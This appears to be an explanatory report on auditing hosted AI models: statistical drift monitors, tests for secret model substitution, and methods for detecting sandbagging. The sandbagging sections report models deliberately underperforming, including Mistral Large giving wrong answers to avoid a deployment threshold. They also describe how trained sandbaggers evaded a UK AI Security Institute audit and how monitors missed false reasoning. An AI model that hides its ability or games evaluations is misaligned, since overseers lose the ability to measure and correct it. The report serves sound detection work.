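The saving from reusing tasks comes from those that the model reliably passes or reliably fails, because they add no noise to the comparison. If all the tasks are equally hard, reuse saves nothing. For example, if every task has an 80% chance of passing in the first period and a 70% chance in the second, 38% of them will flip, and the formula gives 290 again.

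Running 50 tasks six times each can detect a general decline about as well as running 300 similar tasks once. But if none of the 50 involves dates, repeating them will not reveal a fault that affects only date handling.

### Alarms for repeated tests

A team that tests every day and raises an alarm whenever *p* falls below 0.05 has the same multiple-testing problem as a developer who tries 20 triggers. Over 30 independent daily tests with no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%.

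AI Stupid Level has retracted all 446 incidents recorded by its hourly check for sudden collapses. Until September 2026, the check recorded an incident whenever the 24-hour average fell by 10%, without testing for statistical significance, and the site cut off answers at 500 tokens. The new version compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous week and requires a fall of at least 12 points with *p* below 0.01.

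For slower declines, the site uses the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up small shortfalls. Each day, a program subtracts the day's score from the running average, subtracts one more point as a tolerance, and adds the result to a total. It raises an alarm when the total is more than 30 points above its lowest level so far. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, but the shortfalls from a lasting decline add up. After a 5-point fall, each day adds about 4 points, so the alarm comes after about eight days.

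The site simulated the test on scores with different amounts of day-to-day noise. Each cell gives the share of lasting drops that the test caught within 30 days, then the median delay.

| Noise (standard deviation) | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | One per 4,400 days |
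| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | One per 180 days |

Noisy scores make both early alarms and false alarms more common, because noise alone pushes the total part of the way to the threshold. Even a low false alarm rate adds up over many models. If 75 detectors each produced one false alarm per 4,400 days, together they would produce one about every two months.

The test misses lasting drops of about 2 points or less, and it can miss larger ones that end quickly. One of Anthropic's faults in August 2025 affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, according to a company notice that Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. A 5-point drop of that length would usually end before the test raised an alarm. The hourly check is faster, but it would not flag a drop of only 5 points.

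### Public trackers of coding models

AI Stupid Level's coding test has seven tasks. In six, a model gets a small software project with a bug report written as a user's complaint, and in the seventh it writes a single difficult function. Each model attempts every task seven times every four hours, and its score on each task is the median of the seven attempts. That makes 294 attempts a day, about the number the formula requires to detect a 10-point fall, but they cover only seven different tasks.

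Taking the median of seven attempts stops one unlucky attempt from moving the score, but it also hides rare faults. If a fault independently ruins 0.8% of attempts at a task the model otherwise always passes, the chance that it ruins at least four of the seven is about one in seven million. A separate consistency measure, worth 10% of the score, might still register the occasional failure.

AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* listed 75 active detectors on November 8, 2026, three for each of 25 models, and none had fired. Five days later, the site's *Claude Opus 5* page gave that model a combined score of 94 ± 2.3 for coding, reasoning and tool use. The margin is a 95% interval based on variation between runs. If a later score had the same margin, the difference between the two would have a margin of about 3.3 points (2.3 × √2), so a fall to 91 would not be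 statistically significant.

The same page gives Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Opus model, a score of 95 and the much older Opus 4.6, released in February, a score of 91. Replacing the newer model with the older one would therefore lower the score by only about four points. The two might score very differently on a firm's own work, so a steady public score offers limited reassurance.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a news summary, describes another tracker, which runs 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks a day. The benchmark's public set contains 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. MarginLab runs the tasks in Claude Code itself rather than through the API, so its tracker could have detected the kind of product change that hurt users in spring 2026.

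MarginLab counts a change as significant if it exceeds about ±13.8% with 50 results (one day's worth), ±4.8% with 350, or ±2.3% with 1,400. It would detect a real drop exactly as large as the threshold only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the drop would have to be about 1.4 times as large, or nearly 20% on a single day's results. The length limits Anthropic added to Claude Code in April lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% and lasted four days. MarginLab would have collected 200 results in that time, too few to detect a 3% drop reliably.

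Fullscript reports that OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, found 30% of its tasks broken, and stopped recommending it. Broken tasks distort a tracker's results less than a ranking of models, because the same tasks are broken in both periods. But a task that rejects every correct answer can't reveal a drop, so at that rate only 35 of a tracker's 50 tasks may be useful.

### Model equality testing

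A fixed test set measures whether answers have become worse, while other tests check whether an endpoint serves the claimed model. This second kind matters most to people who rent an open model from one of many hosts or buy access to a closed model through a reseller.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the basic approach. A user sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, such as the published weights, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. She then measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character:

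distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 30% of positions, as do two answers from the endpoint, while a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. If both groups came from the same model, the expected distance would be zero. To see whether 0.10 could be due to chance, the user repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and counts how often the distance is at least 0.10.

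In simulations with 25 prompts, this test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues compressed or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognize their text). It always detected a completely different model, except within the Llama family, where it had about 75% power against the closest relatives.

The researchers then tested 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies in summer 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this interest and says the company did not know about the research until its release.

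A user can apply the same test to a closed model by using an endpoint's earlier answers as the reference. This would reveal a change but not whether the endpoint served the right model to begin with. *AgentProv* (2026) extends the method to AI agents by comparing how often they choose each tool, rather than what they write.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduced the number of answers needed from the endpoint to one per prompt. The user sends the endpoint 100 ordinary prompts and generates 100 answers to each on her own copy of the model. For every token in an answer, she uses that copy to find the token's rank among the possible next tokens. The average of the logarithms of these ranks measures how unusual the answer is for the model.

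She then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among her own 100. If the same model wrote it, every position is equally likely, so about ten of the endpoint's 100 answers should fall in each tenth of the range. If 30 fall in the most surprising tenth, something is different. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions are from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on three small models, varying the share of answers that came from a compressed version from none to all. Averaged over these mixtures, it detected 4-bit versions 39–64% of the time, compared with 21–63% for model equality testing with the same number of API calls. It detected the 8-bit versions of two models only about 5% of the time on average, which is no more than its intended false-alarm rate. It detected hidden instructions designed to remove a model's safety limits 86–90% of the time.

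A harmless difference can set off a test. Model equality testing flagged one host's version of a Mistral model every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character one position out of line with the reference. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time. The rank-based test had flagged the same endpoint 19% of the time.

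### Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting

The rank-based test needs the model's weights, so it can't check a reseller of Claude or GPT. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses the official API as the reference instead. Its test relies on obscure numerical facts, which might include the year a minor railway station opened. Most models know common facts, and no model gives consistent answers about extremely obscure ones. Between these extremes, there are questions that a model answers the same way every time, often wrongly, while other models give different answers.

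The auditor first asks the official model to propose such questions and keeps those it answers consistently. She then asks them all again to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, the answers to 4.3% of 681 questions changed. To allow for chance, the method uses the upper end of a confidence interval for that rate, about 6.4%. She then puts the questions to the suspect endpoint and counts the mismatches. A binomial test flags the endpoint if it has more mismatches than a true rate of 6.4% would plausibly produce, which for this model means roughly 8% or more.

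Fang and colleagues tested 16 models, and the method caught all 155 substitutions by a cheaper model or one in the same price range. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the right model, or in 28 more with newer models in September 2026. With only 44 checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Fang and colleagues also checked 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which claimed to serve Claude. On one platform, answers from the supposed Opus 4.6 differed from the official model's 47.9% of the time. Two of the other flagged endpoints had mismatch rates of 8.2% and 9.0%, close to the threshold. Among seven platforms that sold Opus 4.6 in a cheap and an expensive tier, the test flagged five of the cheap tiers and one of the expensive ones. They don't claim to know the cause in any of these cases.

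The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding the one-time work of preparing the questions. But the method assumes the official API is genuine, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic serves the model it advertises.

The table compares the three tests. The false-alarm figures in the first and last rows come from Fang and colleagues, who had an interest in their own method doing well.

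| Test | Reference | Requests to the endpoint | False alarms on the right model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers from a trusted copy | 200–250 | 1 of 16, but 29 of 30 with changed instructions and settings |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The model's weights | 100 | 6–9% when only the graphics processor differed |
| Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting | The official API | 105–681 questions, up to ten per request | 0 of 16, and 0 of 30 with changed instructions and settings |

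It is debatable whether the 29 alarms were false. A new system prompt changes a model's text, so the equality test correctly detected a difference. The alarms count as false only because the auditors wanted to know whether the model was the same.

### What tests of the text cannot settle

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat several of these checks in their 2025 audit of model substitution. They trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name didn't help either, since a compressed Llama still gives its name as Llama.

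Substituting only a few answers also evaded detection. When 20% of answers came from a compressed model, model equality testing flagged the endpoint no more often than chance. Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting also struggles with small shares. To reach a 95% detection rate, Fang and colleagues needed two rounds of questions and a substitute that handled 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models. None of these tests would detect a provider that replaces 1% of answers.

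A provider may also recognize test queries and give them special treatment. Public benchmark questions are the easiest to recognize, and ten copies of one unusual prompt may also stand out. Private tasks that resemble normal work and change from time to time reduce the risk but don't remove it. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) acknowledges that none of its controls rules out recognition by a provider.

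Even a clear result applies to a sample of answers, not to any single one. *DiFR* (2025) points out that both model equality testing and the rank-based test compare distributions without fixing the random draws behind each answer. The developer could show that an endpoint was probably serving the wrong model in March, but not that that model wrote her date-merging function.

### Log probabilities and hardware attestation

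Some providers return each token's log probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Log probabilities are much more informative than text alone. Suppose a model begins a function with the same token 80% of the time, and a change on the server lowers this to 70%. Using only the text, a developer would need about 290 answers from before the change and another 290 from after it to detect the difference. With log probabilities, she would see the token's value fall from −0.22 to −0.36 by comparing one response from before the change with one from after.

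She would still need a baseline, because log probabilities shift slightly even when nothing important has changed. Cai and colleagues found differences between software versions and between types of graphics processor, even in a controlled test, but still rated log probabilities as the strongest check that software alone can offer. She could use them to monitor an endpoint for changes without a copy of the model's weights, but she would need one to verify that the model is genuine. Providers can also withhold log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic returned none.

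Hardware attestation lets a user check which model is running without guessing from its output. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and weights inside and signs it. The user compares that fingerprint with the published one for the genuine model.

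Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. With one request at a time, output fell from 117 tokens per second to 99, or about 15%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to normal service, total output fell by only 3%, although the wait for the first token rose by 16%.

The harder problem is getting providers to take part. They have to offer the service and publish something to compare the fingerprint with, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation also covers only what goes into the fingerprint, and it can't show that the software works well. In August 2025, a bug in Anthropic's own sampling code dropped the most probable token, and a chip would have correctly signed the code with that bug in it.

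### The right model can still give worse answers

A model can easily pass an identity test while giving worse answers. In spring 2026, Claude Code users had the right model, but with lower effort, missing reasoning or a harmful instruction about length. Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting would probably have missed all three problems, because its questions, such as what year a railway station opened, take little reasoning and few words to answer. Changed instructions also have little effect on its results, which makes it useful for identifying a model but poor at detecting harmful instructions.

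The two tests that compare text are more sensitive to hidden instructions, but Zhu and colleagues stopped each answer after 30 tokens, and Gao and colleagues stopped after 50 in their main test. A fault that appears only after an hour's break in a long coding session would not show up in answers that short.

A watermark, a missing space or a narrower choice of words also changes the distribution of answers without necessarily making them worse. On coding tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' answer distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. Cai and colleagues compared a large Llama model with a compressed version on four benchmarks. The compressed version scored 77.8% on general knowledge, compared with 78.2% for the original, and 87.5% on school math, compared with 88.4%. It did slightly better on the other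 two. A customer sold the compressed version as the original would have been misled, but might have lost almost nothing in quality.

If the developer's pass rate falls while the endpoint still appears to serve the right model, she should check effort, instructions and the software around the model before accusing anyone of substitution. If the identity test fails while her pass rate holds, she has a reason to complain to the provider but no evidence that her code got worse. If her pass rate falls and the identity test fails, substitution is a likely explanation, though a faulty server running the genuine model could produce the same results.

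## Telling withheld ability from missing ability

Suppose the pass rate on the developer's private test set was 90% for months and is now 75%. The developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model is still able to solve the tasks it now fails. It may be unable to, for example because the provider has substituted a smaller model. Or it may still be able to, but something is holding it back, such as a hidden instruction, a provider-imposed limit, or sandbagging by the model itself.

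The difference matters because withheld ability can sometimes be recovered. A Claude Code user in March 2026 could get back some of the lost quality by raising the reasoning effort, but no setting makes a small model as capable as a large one. Safety testers have more at stake, because they may take a low score on a test of dangerous skills as evidence that a model is safe to release.

### Where a weaker model fails

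A naturally weaker model should lose most of its points on hard questions. Test designers describe this with item response theory, which places the difficulty *b* of each question and the ability *θ* of each model on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 2, a strong model (*θ* = 1) almost always gets an easy question (*b* = −2) right and gets a hard one (*b* = 1) right half the time. A weaker model (*θ* = 0) has a 98% chance on the easy question but only a 12% chance on the hard one.

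Suppose something spoils a quarter of the strong model's answers regardless of difficulty. Its chance of answering correctly falls to about 75% on the easy question and 37.5% on the hard one. It then fails more easy questions than the weaker model but also solves more hard ones.

The wrong answers may also differ. A weak model usually goes wrong because it has misunderstood something, while a model that could have solved the question has to reach a wrong answer some other way, which may leave a pattern in its errors.

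*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), a study of models on medical exam questions, found more statistically odd response patterns where a model's ability was low. A few surprising successes on hard questions are therefore weak evidence that a model is holding back.

### An adjustable weakening

Gan and colleagues weakened a model on purpose and compared it with a naturally smaller one to see whether the two fail differently. Their 1,985 test items are split about equally among mathematics, code, multiple-choice reasoning, and tool calls. They rated each item's difficulty from the answers of six open models, each run at two temperatures.

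They started with a Qwen model that has 4 billion parameters (weights) and trained a small add-on to make it copy the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A dial sets how strongly the add-on acts. At zero, the original model is unchanged. At one, the add-on acts as trained, and higher settings exaggerate its effect. On multiple-choice questions, they used the dial to aim for 80% and 60% of the original model's score and missed by 1.9 points on average.

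Instructions gave far less control over accuracy. Claude Opus 5 normally scored 96.8% on these questions. It scored 98.0% when instructed to answer only 60% of them correctly, and 22.4% when instructed to answer only 40% correctly.

The researchers then set the dial so that the weakened model scored about as well as the small one. The top row of the table includes questions without a usable difficulty rating.

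| Multiple-choice reasoning | Naturally small model | Weakened larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Correct, easy third | 83.3% | 78.2% |
| Correct, middle third | 86.7% | 79.7% |
| Correct, hard third | 15.2% | 41.4% |
| Share of the most common answer letter | 27% | 46% |

The weakened model solved 41% of the hard questions, compared with 15% for the small model, but it missed more of the easy ones. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The small model was one of the six models used to rate difficulty, so some questions count as hard partly because it failed them.

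The weakened model also favored the letter D, and did so more as the researchers weakened it further. At the strongest setting, up to 97% of its new errors were D answers, and its accuracy was 23.7%, the same as the share of questions whose correct answer was D. No unweakened model in the difficulty pool gave any one letter more than 30% of the time. When the researchers weakened two Llama models by the same method, both favored A.

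A model gives each letter a numerical score and picks the highest. At half strength, the add-on raised D's score by 1.14 on average and changed the others by 0.4 at most. In the answers that changed, the model's first choice had only a small lead, 1.07 on average, compared with 4.99 where the answer stayed the same.

Gan and colleagues then subtracted the average shift from a heavily weakened model, and its accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%. The original model scored 89.4%, so this recovered more than half of the lost ability. A preference for one letter had been hiding it, but the shift doesn't explain the rest of the loss.

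A tester could spot this with fairly little testing by counting answer letters. About 97 answers from each model would be enough to tell 46% from 27%, according to the formula for comparing two pass rates. But she would need a multiple-choice test and a small model for comparison.

Some models that are merely told to underperform show a similar pattern. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Llama 3 8B answered E or F 58% of the time when told to do badly on ten-option questions. The instruction raised its accuracy by 32.7 points on physics questions whose correct answer was E. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), found that the preference for certain positions persisted when the options were shuffled.

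However, an even spread of answer letters doesn't show that a model is answering as accurately as it can. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student would, its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 32%, but it still used all four letters at similar rates.

### Natural-looking errors in tool calls

A tool call names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a city and a date for a weather service. It has no answer letters, so a weakened model can't default to one. On tool calls, the weakened Qwen model's errors were similar to the small model's. When the weakened model got an argument wrong, it supplied a wrong value 95% of the time and left the argument out 5% of the time, compared with 89% and 11% for the small model.

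Gan and colleagues summarize such comparisons with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For tool calls it was 0.09. The weakened model's losses also followed task difficulty more closely than on multiple-choice questions.

This result comes from one family of models. A repeat with Llama was inconclusive because the small Llama model got only 5.4% of tool calls right, which left little to imitate.

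Bill-splitting functions and market-size memos don't have answer letters either, so a weakened model might be just as hard to detect from them. The suite included code, but many long programs hit the length limit, and the researchers did not attempt the same comparison there.

### How the errors looked to human readers

Two annotators independently sorted 740 transcripts by type of error without knowing which system had written them. The types included mistakes in calculation, method and comprehension, with a separate label for answers that were actually correct. The annotators chose the same label 95.5% of the time.

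On reasoning questions, error types did not distinguish the weakened model from the small one. Mistakes in method made up 40% of the weakened model's errors and 41% of the small model's. Comprehension mistakes made up 42% and 40%, and calculation mistakes 16% and 18%. The divergence between the two error distributions rounded to 0.00.

The annotators labeled errors and were not asked to identify the weakened model, so the result is only indirect evidence about users. A reader looking for a weakened model might have noticed something the labels don't record, such as the many answers of D, or she might have done no better than guessing.

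The labels may also have been too coarse for this task. The error types of a deliberately sabotaged system, included as a check, differed from the small model's by 0.21 overall but by only 0.02 on reasoning. Because even open sabotage barely changed the mix of labels on reasoning, a match there between the other two systems is weaker evidence that their errors are alike.

The researchers used the dial to weaken models with at most 9 billion parameters, and they trained each configuration only once. Nobody has shown that a much larger model would produce the same pattern of letters, or that its errors would look as ordinary to a reader.

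### Scores below chance

Psychologists have a test for patients who may be faking memory loss. On questions with two options, a patient who remembers nothing should be right about half the time. If she scores far below half, she probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

The same logic applies to a model. Take 100 four-option questions on which each letter is correct 25 times. A model that guesses at random should get about 25 right, and its chance of getting 12 or fewer is:

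Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(100−*k*), for *k* = 0 to 12, ≈ 0.001

or about once in a thousand tries. A habit of choosing one letter does not produce such a score, because a model that always answers D gets exactly 25. If the answer key is unbalanced, a one-letter habit can score no lower than the share of the rarest correct letter, which in Gan and colleagues' test was D's 23.7%.

Two leading models scored far below that floor when told to do badly. Claude Opus 5 answered three of 250 questions correctly (1.2%) when asked to score 20%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same result when asked to score 30%. Guessing would have given each about 60 correct answers, so both must have used what they knew to avoid the right ones. Claude's 22.4% in the earlier test is also below the floor, but a model that was guessing could easily have scored that.

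*Below-Chance Blindness* tested three smaller models told to underperform in four subjects, with 500 ten-option questions each. None of the 12 results was below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. When told to pick the *least likely* answer instead, those two fell below chance in most subjects, once to 2.4%, so they could avoid correct answers.

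A score above chance does not rule out withheld ability. A model that normally scores 90% could deliberately miss a third of the questions it would have answered correctly and still score 60%. Scores below chance are rare even among people who fake an impairment.

A very low score also needs checking. If the grading software reads every A as a B, a perfect model will score close to zero. Questions with a tempting wrong option can pull a weak model below chance. Gan and colleagues' small model got 15% on the hard third of a four-option test, where guessing would give about 25%, although nobody had told it to fail. Those were questions that it and similar models had tended to get wrong, so testers should not choose questions that way for a below-chance test.

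A sound below-chance result shows that the model avoided correct answers, but not why. Claude and Gemini did so because they were instructed to. The result would be evidence against the common causes of silent quality drops, such as an overloaded server or a cheaper model, because these do not make a model avoid correct answers. A developer whose model has one of these faults will therefore almost never see a score that low.

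### Noise injection

Another method is to make small random changes to a model's weights and see whether its score improves. If the model isn't sandbagging, its score should stay about the same or fall. In a sandbagging model, the changes may raise the score by disrupting whatever is holding back the answers before they do much harm to the underlying ability.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) tried this with up to 100 noise strengths and five random patterns, then divided the best score under noise by the score without it. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models doing their best, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models told to underperform. For the underperforming models, the paper reports a significant gain in all 17 combinations of model and test. A ratio of 10.3 is only possible when the starting score is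 below 10%, so that gain is less dramatic than it sounds.

A simple classifier using only this ratio distinguished sandbagging models from honest ones with 96% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. Two models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password also improved, one about threefold and the other fivefold.

In the most realistic test, Mistral Large came across a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics. Without being told to underperform, it then solved only 66.6% of 30 school problems. It wrote in its reasoning that it would give a wrong answer to stay under the threshold. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30 and did not mention the note's incentives in their reasoning.

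### The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging audit

A year later, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organizers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three withheld no ability, but the red team had given two of them strange habits and disguised the third as a larger model.

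The blue team had to identify which of the five models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had made them. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts, and examine signals inside the models. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

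| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

A verdict counted as correct if the blue team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model, or at 50% or less for an honest one. The team got one model right in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one, it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The scoring rule rewarded extreme probabilities, so the team may have felt less certain than the table suggests.

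Cedar had learned to imitate a real smaller model, so its mistakes looked like that model's. The honest models looked suspicious for harmless reasons. Baobab scored 49.9% on a science test, and an automated transcript reader suggested that it might be aiming for 50%. Different prompts raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's, and even unrelated text such as Bible verses could raise scores.

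Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations, did better. Their readings on Cedar were clearly raised across many tasks. But double negatives also raised the readings, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to change its verdict.

The most effective method was training-based elicitation, in which testers train a model to do a task well and see how much its score rises. The blue team restored Cedar's full performance by training it on a single correct example per task, written by a stronger model. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but the researchers later found that it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

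Oak's password had raised the same score by only 13 points, so a large gain from training doesn't measure how much a model was withholding. Training can also improve an honest model, as it did Baobab, whose 10-point gain on the science test kept the blue team convinced that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than proving it, and recommend that developers train models on the task this way before relying on a test of dangerous skills.

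After the contest, the researchers tried noise injection. The best score under noise was on average 9% higher than the score without it on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, and 4% higher on tasks where they performed well. That difference is much too small to identify a sandbagging model reliably. Models that had only been told to underperform roughly doubled their scores under noise, in line with Tice and colleagues' results. Noise therefore seems to work well on models told to underperform but much less well on models carefully trained to imitate a weaker one, although the two password-trained models in the 2024 study did respond strongly.

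The red team's job was to build systems that could resist an audit. Accidental faults are not designed to escape notice, so the earlier trial round, which used simpler models, may be a better guide to ordinary quality drops. In that round, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and accused no honest ones. The false alarms in the main contest still matter to ordinary users, because real models have odd habits too. Ten models and a single blue team are too few to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for any of the methods.

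### What an API customer can use

A customer who can only send requests and read answers can use the methods in the first three rows of this table.

| Method | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting answer letters and failures by difficulty | Answers, plus a weaker model for comparison | Little to count outside multiple-choice tests |
| Below-chance test | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Misses any model that scores above chance |
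| Trying different prompts and settings | Ordinary requests | Honest models improve too |
| Probes | The model's internal calculations | Odd habits set them off |
| Noise injection | Permission to change the weights | Weak against careful imitation |
| Training-based elicitation | Permission to train the model | Teaches honest models as well |

Anyone can use the last three methods on their own copy of an open model, but testing that copy would not reveal a hidden instruction that a hosting company adds. Users could apply training-based elicitation to a closed model only if the provider let customers train it.

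Some products also show the model's reasoning, which would have revealed that Mistral Large was withholding ability. This helps but isn't dependable. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* cites a study in which leading models wrote false reasoning and underperformed without a monitor noticing in 16–36% of cases.

Changing the settings is the most useful of these methods for the developer whose pass rate fell from 90% to 75%. If higher reasoning effort, a fresh conversation or a direct API request restores the score to 90% in repeated tests, the model still had the ability, and she has a good clue to what was suppressing it. If nothing helps, the ability may be gone, or something she cannot change may still be suppressing it.
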